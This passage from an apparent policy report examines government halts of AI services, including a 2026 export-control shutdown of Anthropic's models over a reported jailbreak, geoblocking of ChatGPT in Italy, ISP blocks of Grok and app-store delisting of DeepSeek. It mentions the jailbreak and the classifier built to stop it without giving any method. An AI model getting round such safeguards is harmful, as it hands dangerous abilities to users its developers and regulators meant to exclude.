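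Switching everything off was the only way Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening. With several weeks' warning, it could have asked business customers to certify which of their staff were allowed to use the models, and asked individuals for documents. Many people would have refused or given up, but some permitted users would have kept their access. R Street Institute therefore goes too far in calling compliance by any narrower means "completely impossible". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives a more cautious account of Anthropic's position, which is that it could not block only foreign persons on short notice.

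A few weeks earlier, the government had become worried about one Anthropic customer, a global telecommunications company with access to an earlier Mythos model, and had asked Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic did so quickly, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. No other customer had to lose access, because Anthropic knew which accounts belonged to the company.

Commerce returned to this kind of distinction when it began to relax the directive. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter listed specific organisations. Anthropic no longer had to know a user's nationality, only whether the user's employer was on the list.

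### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks over the weekend after the shutdown. The talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, but by Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a deal. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
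|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with Anthropic and the government discussing wider access |

In the meantime, Anthropic had given Fable 5 a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests, trained to recognise the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

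In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had likewise made changes to get back into Italy in 2023, but the Italian regulator could only offer it access to one country, while Anthropic was bargaining for its entire market.

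### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic says the government first raised a national security threat in the call that set the 90-minute deadline, and did not explain what the threat was.

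Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who had access to its strongest models. They had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials also reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

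According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for such assessments.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out a lawyer's case for stopping access before the technical details are settled. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first, because someone may use the jailbreak while the details are still being argued.

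### The critics' objections

Much of the criticism concerned the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders of computer systems normally ask. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter urging the White House to lift the controls. They argued that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the shutdown had taken a useful tool away from defenders.

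Anthropic later tested the claim. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If that is right, the directive kept very little from foreign attackers, who could get the same help from a model the US government could not switch off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris had reached a similar view independently.

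The government's best reply is that it was worried about what the next jailbreak might release. An administration official told Axios that other models did not raise the same concern because they had not reached Mythos's level. Anthropic itself had written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The dispute was therefore partly about whether a minor failure of the safeguards justifies halting a model because of the dangerous abilities they block. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

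Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce might answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because the rules do not count the mere possibility of access to technology as a release.

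One of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including American allies. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but found it far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

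Members of Congress from both parties also objected to the process. Four of them asked Lutnick what evidence he had, and whether other models with the same abilities, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He also said AI companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. By then OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so the government could restrict a second company's model without an order.

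### What happened when OpenAI left Italy

The Fable 5 shutdown left no one with access, so it offers no evidence about how well geoblocking works. The best evidence is several years old and concerns ChatGPT. OpenAI geoblocked Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after the Garante's order, and three studies compared programmers there with those in neighbouring or similar countries. All three used public GitHub records, which show the time and author of each contribution to a software project.

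| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period after the block began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Five working days | About 50% fewer users with a listed organisation published a release on the first two days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No significant change in overall output |
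| *Beyond Code*, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks of the block and four weeks after it | Productivity down 6.4% during the block |

The 50% drop in the first study is small in absolute terms because releases are rare. On a given day, about 2.4% of the users with a listed organisation published one, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points.

The same study found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point index of relative search interest on the first working day of the block. Over the whole week, they averaged about 21 points above the level the researchers expected without the block. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that websites and networks find harder to recognise, rose by about 9% that week, while use of Tor's public entry points barely changed.

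Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their earlier paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, that no longer uses releases as a main measure. They found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output. But the share of users who closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day, a routine task, fell by about a third from 1.4%. Less experienced users produced more in the first days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time on its wrong answers.

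*Beyond Code* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It found that ChatGPT helped their productivity most, so they lost the most when it became unavailable. It attributes the difference from Kreitmeir and Raschky's result to the length of the period studied, since four days are too short to capture work that goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. The studies also used different comparison countries and counted different kinds of activity, so the length of the period may not explain the whole difference.

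If the longer study is right, geoblocking had more effect than the first suggested. If nearly everyone had found a way around the block within two days, developers' productivity should not have stayed lower for the next four weeks. Some developers may have been unable to use a VPN at work, since many companies forbid it on their devices and networks. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available and may have reduced the loss.

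None of these studies observed who was using ChatGPT, and programmers are more likely than most people to know how a VPN works. The results therefore cannot be used to set a value for w among Italian users in general.

### ChatGPT in papers from countries where OpenAI barred it

Bao and colleagues tried to detect use of ChatGPT itself in countries that OpenAI had never served. They studied preprints, which are research papers that scientists post online before peer review, from three large servers covering fields from physics to medicine. At the time, ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, such as "delve" and "intricate", so papers written with its help tended to contain more of them.

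To train a classifier to spot these traces, the researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The classifier learned to tell the polished versions from the originals. It used four standard statistical methods, each of which estimated the probability that ChatGPT had worked on an abstract, and flagged the abstract if the average was above 50%.

By August 2023, the classifier's results implied that scientists had used ChatGPT for about 12.6% of preprints. Use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not allow it, such as China, Russia and Iran. It is unclear from the paper's abstract whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the rate in permitted countries were 12%, a relative increase would put the barred countries at about 13%, while a difference in percentage points would put them at almost 20%. The researchers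 tested the gap with linear regression, which normally gives percentage points when the outcome is a simple yes or no, so the larger gap is more likely.

More than 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, so the finding is mostly about Chinese scientists, who may have had more reason than most to want help with English. To allow for this, the researchers compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use in the barred ones. Chinese chatbots do not explain the result either, because the gap appeared before the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

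The classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, presumably almost all in error. These errors are unlikely to have created the gap, because the error rate was about the same for barred and permitted countries on one set of preprints and higher for permitted countries on the other. A harder problem is that the study detects polished text but cannot show who polished it. A co-author in a permitted country or a paid editor might have used ChatGPT on a Chinese scientist's abstract.

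Bao and colleagues found that geoblocking did not keep ChatGPT use among Chinese scientists below the level elsewhere. Their conclusion that geoblocking failed in science goes further than this evidence, because nobody knows how much these scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had allowed it. Scientists also have unusually good technical support, foreign colleagues and a professional reason to get around the block, so their use is weak evidence of how the rest of the population behaves.

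More recent accounts from AI companies mostly concern organised use. Anthropic bars access from China but has repeatedly warned that foreign AI developers, including DeepSeek, query its models on a large scale to copy their abilities, according to Harvard Law Review. A company seeking training data for a competing model has far more money and motivation to get past a geoblock than a student seeking help with an essay. These warnings show that geoblocking fails against some of the users it is most meant to stop, but not how many ordinary people in China it keeps out. The Chinese government also blocks foreign chatbots through the country's internet providers, so even a complete count of Chinese users would not isolate the effect of the AI companies' restrictions.

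## Blocking by internet service providers

If a government cannot make a foreign AI provider block users in the country, it can order internet service providers to block the traffic instead. Internet service providers have staff, equipment and usually a licence in the country, so a regulator can enforce an order against them without the AI company's cooperation. But they know far less about the traffic than the AI company does, which limits what they can block.

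### Three places to block a connection

When someone types grok.com into a browser, the browser first asks a resolver for the numeric IP address of Grok's server. A resolver is a computer that looks up addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. Most people use the resolver run by their internet provider. The browser then contacts that address and sets up an encrypted connection, and the first message usually contains the site's name in readable form. After that, the internet provider can see that data is flowing, but not which page the user has opened or what they are asking a chatbot.

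Internet service providers can block a site most easily at the name lookup, by having the resolver return a false answer or none. Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, found that resolvers in China answered requests for blocked AI sites with addresses of companies such as Facebook, Twitter and Dropbox. Some Russian resolvers sent users to a page announcing the block, while others replied that the site did not exist.

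An internet provider can also discard all traffic to a server's numeric address, whatever name the user typed, or install equipment that reads the site's name in the opening message and cuts the connection. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) is a nonprofit that collects tests of blocked sites from volunteers. Its *Measuring Internet Censorship* reports that governments increasingly interfere with connections at the opening message. The user then sees an ordinary connection error instead of a notice, so a block is hard to tell from a fault.

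| Where the block acts | Cost | Precision | Damage to unrelated sites | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Low, since internet providers already run resolvers | A whole site name, but not one page or feature | Usually little | Easy for users who change resolver or use a VPN |
| Numeric address | Low | Everything at that address | Potentially large, because sites share addresses | Users need a VPN, but the site can move to a new address |
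| Inspection of the connection | High, since special equipment has to examine the traffic | A whole site name | Usually little | Users need a VPN or software that hides the site's name |

The damage from blocking an address depends on who else uses it. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) checked several security block lists, found that almost half of the listed addresses hosted only one domain, and concluded that modern lists do little collateral damage. But at least one of those lists consisted of addresses recently used in password-guessing attacks, which are unlikely to resemble the addresses of a popular website. Many large sites use a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which serves many customers from the same addresses. OONI notes that Spain has intermittently blocked parts of the web by targeting Cloudflare infrastructure used by illegal football streams.

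A VPN gets round all three kinds of block, because the internet provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN company. A government can try to block VPNs as well, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that employees commonly use them to connect to their employers' systems. Some governments accept this kind of disruption to legitimate uses. Iran has blocked encrypted name lookups since at least 2020, and in November 2024 Russia blocked a technology that hides the site's name in the opening message. Both countries are also experimenting with networks that carry only approved sites.

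Network blocking is also limited because an internet provider can only block traffic that crosses its own network. This limit matters more for AI than for most websites. If a company in Manila sells a product that runs on servers in Singapore and sends requests to Grok's API from there, Philippine internet providers don't carry those requests and can't block them.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

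Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has its own website and app and is also built into Musk's social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed.

Before restricting Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards (Wong, 2026, *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*). X replied on 7 and 9 January, but the MCMC found that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images after Grok had made them. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it the next day, making them the first countries to do so (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

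The Philippines followed on 16 January. Its technology ministry asked the telecoms regulator to block Grok nationwide within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026), and users were losing access that afternoon.

None of the three countries needed a new AI law. The Philippines relied on its laws against child pornography and cybercrime, and Malaysia relied on a 1998 communications act. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that all three could act quickly because they already had the legal and technical means to block pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

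### Why Grok stayed available inside X

BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reported that when customers of the internet provider Globe tried to open grok.com, their browsers warned that the connection was not private. The warning appeared because the security certificate, which proves a site's identity, came from a Globe address called "forbiddenaccess". One would expect this error if Globe's resolver had sent the browser to Globe's own server instead of Grok's. The telecoms regulator's earlier blocks on unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges had produced the same error.

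Malaysia probably used name lookups too. Nurliza (2026), in *Internet Censorship Update*, confirmed in March 2026 that the country had blocked an unrelated website this way, by directing lookups to an address belonging to the MCMC. Technical evidence about Indonesia is more limited, but Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* cites users in both countries who found the separate website blocked and contrasted it with the version inside X.

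Blocking the domain grok.com does not affect x.com. Because X encrypts its traffic, an internet provider cannot block Grok there without blocking the whole social network. The three governments left X open. BitPinas reported that Grok still worked on X from the Philippines, although some people using the X app saw a "Connection Issue" notice when they tried it. Perhaps part of the app depended on a blocked domain.

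Inspecting connections would have had the same limitation, since it also identifies only the site. X itself could have switched Grok off for one country without affecting anything else.

### What X promised and when access returned

| Country | Block began | Access returned | Days | What the authorities said they had received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 | A pledge to disable image manipulation and exclude pornography |
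| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 | Confirmation that X had added safety measures |
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February, conditionally | 22 | A letter promising stronger safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for incidents |

Sources disagree about when Indonesia restored access to Grok. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) listed it on 26 January among the countries that had already done so. But *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance* (Werner, 2026) says the Indonesian communications ministry announced the conditional restoration in a press release dated 1 February. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes the ministry as calling X's letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would keep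 testing the safeguards and could block Grok again.

The Philippine authorities described a broader promise than the one xAI made in public. They said xAI would disable the features that could produce deepfakes and remove pornographic material entirely, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). In its own statement, quoted in Delumen's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (2026), xAI said the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised to restrict some image features by country where local law required it.

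### Barriers or pressure

The blocks were weak barriers. The Indonesian ministry had acted over fake pornography on X, but Grok stayed available there. In the earlier formula, c (the share of a route's use that an order covers) was close to zero for Grok inside X. The blocks also could stop only people in the three countries from making images. Only a change to Grok itself could prevent someone in Brazil from making a fake nude of an Indonesian woman and posting it on X, where people in Indonesia could see it.

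The governments presented the blocks as a way to get such a change. Trajano notes that all three tied the return of access to better safeguards. The governments got promises within about three weeks, while Italy's order to DeepSeek had produced no comparable result in a year. X also stood to lose much more than Grok's website. X is registered with the Indonesian government as an online service, and a government that had just blocked grok.com could have blocked x.com next.

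The timing supports this reading only in part. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reports that X had already limited image generation on 9 January, the day before the first block. X announced the worldwide limit on editing photographs of real people a few days after the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, but by then regulators in Britain and elsewhere in Europe were also looking into Grok, and California, which can enforce its decisions against X far more easily than Indonesia can, had just opened an investigation.

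The case that blocking changed X's conduct is weakest for the Philippines. AFP's *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026) reported that X announced the worldwide limit hours before the government said it would block Grok, and that the telecommunications secretary said the pledge would not affect the plan. Less than a week later, the authorities cited that limit among the corrective steps that justified restoring access. The block may have sped up talks, but X had already made the main change.

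Malaysia has a better claim, since the MCMC had rejected two replies before it acted. X then met its officials on 21 January and told them it had put the required measures in place. But according to Bernama (2026), the Malaysian news agency, the MCMC lifted the restriction on the basis of X's explanations and "initial confirmation", so it relied largely on the company's word. European regulators were not yet satisfied. On 26 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok.

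The blocks probably added to pressure that was already building, and they brought three governments into direct negotiations with X, which had been slow to satisfy Malaysia's regulator. It is much less clear that X would have left Grok unchanged without the blocks.

### Network measurements of AI services

Most of the evidence on how complete the Grok blocks were comes from user reports, because few people test AI services for blocking. OONI has more than 3 billion test results from 30,000 networks, but its volunteers choose what to test. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) analysed OONI data from 12 to 25 April 2026 and found fewer than ten results each for Grok and DeepSeek across all countries, too few to say where either was blocked.

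Voidly, which also makes a VPN, had more data on ChatGPT and Claude. All 14 tests of ChatGPT's website from China failed, while all 14 of Claude's succeeded. People in China could apparently reach Claude's website but were then stopped by Anthropic's own geoblock, while ChatGPT was blocked by both the government and OpenAI.

The same analysis also lists "interference" with ChatGPT in Canada, Germany and the United States, based on one to four results per country. These results are more likely to be ordinary connection failures than government blocks. OONI warns that false positives are common, because an unreliable server or an unstable network can look like censorship.

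Berger and Shavitt's study was much larger but tested only name lookups. In March and April 2024, they sent queries about 61 AI sites to more than 850,000 resolvers around the world. They found large-scale blocking only in China and Russia. In China, 14 of the 61 sites appeared to be blocked, including ChatGPT and the model hub Hugging Face. About 97% of the answers for ChatGPT's address were wrong. In Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own internet rules, only 0.2% of resolvers blocked ChatGPT.

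Lookups for Bard, then Google's chatbot, worked normally in China, but OONI's tests found that China was blocking Bard at a later stage of the connection. A study of lookups alone can therefore miss a block that stops users completely.

Russia's blocking was much less uniform. The large internet provider TransTeleCom blocked the website of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, but Rostelecom and several other big providers did not. Of the 140 TransTeleCom resolvers tested, 40% blocked the site consistently, about 42% never did, and the rest alternated.

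### Italy's letter to internet providers

A lookup block would have suited Italy's case against DeepSeek better than the Grok cases. DeepSeek's chatbot was not part of a social network that the government wanted to keep open, and apps normally look up domain names as browsers do. Internet providers could therefore have cut off most ordinary users of both the website and the installed app, the two routes still open after the Garante's order.

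But no Italian law gave the Garante the power to require internet providers to block DeepSeek. Longo reports that it wrote to AIIP, an association of internet providers that does not include TIM, WindTre or Fastweb, three of the largest. The Garante pointed out DeepSeek's violation but, lacking that power, did not explicitly ask for a block. AIIP said it was open to dialogue but blocked nothing, because it had no obligation to.

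Italian law requires internet providers to block sites for football piracy and illegal betting. The Garante hoped that parliament would pass a similar law or that AGCOM, the communications regulator, which handles the piracy blocks, would help. AGCOM also has powers under the EU's Digital Services Act, but that law does not deal directly with privacy.

DeepSeek's chatbot was still running in December 2025. If the Garante gained a blocking power that year, it had not yet used that power to stop the chatbot.

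### What piracy blocking suggests

Italy's Piracy Shield, a system for blocking football piracy, is one example of such a power. Parliament created it by law in 2023 and amended it in 2024, according to *Piracy Shield* (2025) by EuroISPA, an association of internet providers. Copyright holders report a site's name or numeric address through an online platform, and AGCOM can order internet providers to block it. Providers have 30 minutes to comply, according to *90th Minute*, in which Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed the system's blocking activity to measure its effects.

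APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) summarises research that found the blocks had hit hundreds of legitimate services, often because they shared an address with a pirate stream. According to RIPE Labs, which publishes internet research, the blocks last almost indefinitely even though hosting companies reassign old addresses, so a new customer can receive an address that internet providers blocked because of a previous customer's stream. Meanwhile, pirates moved quickly to new names and addresses. The researchers recommended blocking by name first and setting time limits.

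The 2024 changes also require VPN and DNS companies, wherever they are located, to filter sites, according to Sommese. Enforcing that rule against a VPN company in Panama could be as hard as enforcing the Garante's order against DeepSeek.

It is harder to establish whether Piracy Shield reduced piracy. In October 2024, TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reported on a study suggesting a decline. But TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite 'Piracy Shield' Blocking Efforts* found only a limited effect on piracy rates after thousands of blocks, and its *'Piracy Shield' Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* described data showing no move to legal subscriptions. These findings need not conflict, because traffic to known pirate services can fall either when viewers stop using pirate services or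 when they move to ones the researchers did not count.

Bao and colleagues conclude more generally from earlier research that blocks are unlikely to end piracy but may make it inconvenient enough to discourage casual users.

A block on a chatbot should last longer than a block on a pirate site. A pirate site exists to break the law and can reopen under a new name during a football match, but a company like X or DeepSeek depends on a well-known name and on people's accounts, so it is much less likely to evade a block this way. However, people who lose access to one chatbot can switch to another for free, whereas those who lose a free football stream may have to pay for a legal one. That switch helps a government that objects to one company's handling of data, as Italy did, but not one worried about chatbots in general.

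### VPNs and unofficial resellers

Laws requiring adult websites to check visitors' ages are comparable because they also apply in some countries and not others. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites through two commercial VPN services, connecting from places without such a law. Only one site appeared to detect and block the VPNs, and two more checked ages everywhere. On the remaining 151 sites, or 98%, a visitor could apparently avoid the check by connecting through another country.

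The test shows how easily a VPN gets past these sites' checks, but not how many people use one. It also concerns checks the websites run themselves. An adult site gains visitors by ignoring VPNs, while an AI company that wants to satisfy a regulator can also check phone numbers and payment cards. When an internet provider does the blocking without the company's help, no one makes those extra checks.

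Italian searches for VPNs rose in 2023, which is some evidence of demand, but ChatGPT had few equivalents then. Grok's users in January 2026 had many other chatbots and could still use Grok on X, so fewer of them probably needed a VPN.

Some users turn to resellers instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a substantial market in unofficial services that sell access to leading models, and attributes it partly to AI companies' regional restrictions and partly to their prices. In China, these sellers break both the AI companies' terms and Chinese rules. Some also misrepresent which model a customer is getting. A customer who uses one because of a block may send private data to an unknown company and get answers from a model other than the one advertised.

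## Removal from app stores and refusal of payments

Like internet providers, app stores and payment companies stand between an AI company and its users. Most people get their phone apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and they pay for online services by card or through one of those stores. Apple, Google and the payment companies earn money in most of the countries that might issue a halt order, so a government can put pressure on them even when it cannot reach the AI company.

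A government can keep many apps out of a store, as China has done. Global Voices' *Censorship and isolation as China bans thousands of mobile apps* (2024) counted 170 news apps missing from Apple's Chinese store, including those of the BBC and Reuters, and 96 social media and communication apps, including Skype. Some developers may have stayed away by choice. The same store listed Twitter and Facebook, although China's internet providers blocked both services. A government therefore has to restrict store listings and network access separately.

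### What delisting stops

Apple and Google keep a separate app catalogue for each country, and delisting an app means removing it from one or more of them. In January 2025, an American law led Apple to remove TikTok and other apps made by the Chinese company ByteDance. Apple's support page, reproduced in iClarified's *Apple Confirms TikTok Ban in the U.S. With New Support Document* (2025), explained in unusual detail what iPhone users in the United States could still do.

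| What the user wants to do | Possible after the delisting? |
|---|---|
| Install the app for the first time | No |
| Go on using an installed copy | Yes |
| Update an installed copy | No |
| Reinstall the app after deleting it | No |
| Move the app to a new phone | No |
| Buy something or start a subscription inside the app | No |
| Cancel an existing subscription | Yes |

The store has no control over the company's website, which goes on working unless someone else blocks it.

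Without updates, an installed copy may eventually become insecure or stop working when the phone's operating system changes. The rule about new phones also reduces the number of users gradually. If people replace their phones every three years, and these replacements are spread evenly over time, about 2% of users would lose their copy during a delisting of 26 days, roughly the length of TikTok's absence. About 7% would lose it over 72 days, like DeepSeek's pause in South Korea, and a third would lose it over a year. Delisting does little to stop an app quickly, but a delisting that lasts for years can reduce the number of people who have the app.

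A VPN is less useful against delisting than against network blocking, because it changes the apparent location of a connection but not the country of the user's store account. When DeepSeek withdrew its app in Italy, a security specialist at the VPN company Proton told TechRadar (*DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store*, 2025) that Italians would have to get the app from somewhere other than the two stores. Android phones have long let people install an app from a file on a website, while Apple is much more restrictive. Users can also open a store account in a different country.

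In at least one case, Apple has stopped people from using a foreign store account to get around a delisting. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly geoblocking downloads and updates of ByteDance-owned apps in the US* (2026) describes a Wired investigation in which dozens of users in the United States said they could not download ByteDance's apps, even with valid Chinese store accounts. They saw a message saying that the app was unavailable in the country they were in. The blocked apps include Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot, according to heise's *ByteDance apps from China blocked in US Apple Store*. Apple and ByteDance declined to explain the restriction, but Apple's support page had described a similar rule for foreign visitors a year earlier. A store can evidently use a phone's physical location to enforce a delisting if it has a reason to.

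### Deleting apps from people's phones

Apple and Google can also disable or delete apps that people have already installed, and at least one court has ordered them to do it. In August 2014 a judge in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo ordered them to remove Secret, an app for sharing messages anonymously, from their stores and from their Brazilian users' phones. He gave Microsoft the same order for a similar app on its phones.

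The prosecutor's argument resembles the difficulty the Garante had with DeepSeek eleven years later. According to EFF, a digital rights group, he said that Brazilians had no effective way to defend themselves against defamation on Secret, because a removal request had to go through the foreign ministry, in English, to an American judge. Apple, Google and Microsoft were much easier to reach. AppleInsider's *Apple ordered by Brazilian judge to remotely delete Secret from users' devices* reported that the Brazilian judge gave them ten days to comply, after which each faced a fine of 20,000 reais (about $8,860) a day.

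Within days of the order, Apple had removed Secret from its Brazilian store but had reportedly not begun deleting it from phones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Blocking 'Secret' in Brazilian App Store After Court Ruling* (2014). Google and Microsoft had not yet done either. 9to5Mac reported at the time that Apple could disable apps remotely but had never done so, and 9to5Google's *Brazilian judge orders Google to remove Secret from the Play Store* noted that Google had a similar ability.

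Deleting an app from phones that already have it would make an order against the app far more effective. In the hypothetical case at the start, extending the order from new installs to every installed copy cut remaining use from 78% to 46%. None of the governments that acted against DeepSeek is known to have asked Apple or Google to delete it from users' phones. The companies would have good reason to resist, since deleting an app for one government would make it harder to refuse the next.

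### The Berlin notice to Apple and Google

DeepSeek itself withdrew its app from the Italian and South Korean stores, but it did not do so in Germany. On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, so Kamp asked Apple and Google to remove the app.

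Kamp could have fined the company, but she told reporters that a fine would be pointless because she could not enforce it, according to Stocktwits' *Apple, Google Warned To Remove DeepSeek From App Stores In Germany*. On 27 June she instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said in a press release that DeepSeek stored chat histories, uploaded files and location data on servers in China, where the authorities have extensive access to data held by companies. Kamp said DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that German users' data was protected there to the standard EU law requires. Three other German state authorities supported reporting the app. Regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, and a block would be new, according to heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*.

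Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets any person or organisation notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The platform must examine the notice and make a decision, but it is free to disagree. Under this article, a regulator's notice is no more binding than an ordinary user's, and Kamp acknowledged in a press release that the two companies would decide how to respond.

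A notice creates some legal pressure. A platform is generally not liable for illegal material that it unknowingly stores for others, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the material and leaves it up. Under Article 16, however, a notice counts as such knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That is plausible for a stolen film or a photograph of child abuse, but much less so for a claim about the conditions under which a Chinese company may store German data.

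Google had refused by August, when the news site Pulse-Z quoted it as saying, "We don't intend to remove the app." Apple had not answered, according to Kamp's office. *DeepSeek One Year Later* found in late January 2026 that neither company had followed the request and that both still offered the app in Germany. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble and one of its two authors, writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that both platforms declined, though Apple may have done so only by leaving the app in its store.

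For people in Germany, the notice changed nothing. They could still install and update DeepSeek's app.

### Whether app stores should judge data law

Christakis is also the main critic of the Berlin notice. He objects that it leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute, according to *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of his argument. Notices from national authorities could also split the EU's single market, because a store might remove an app in one country and keep it in another without any court ruling.

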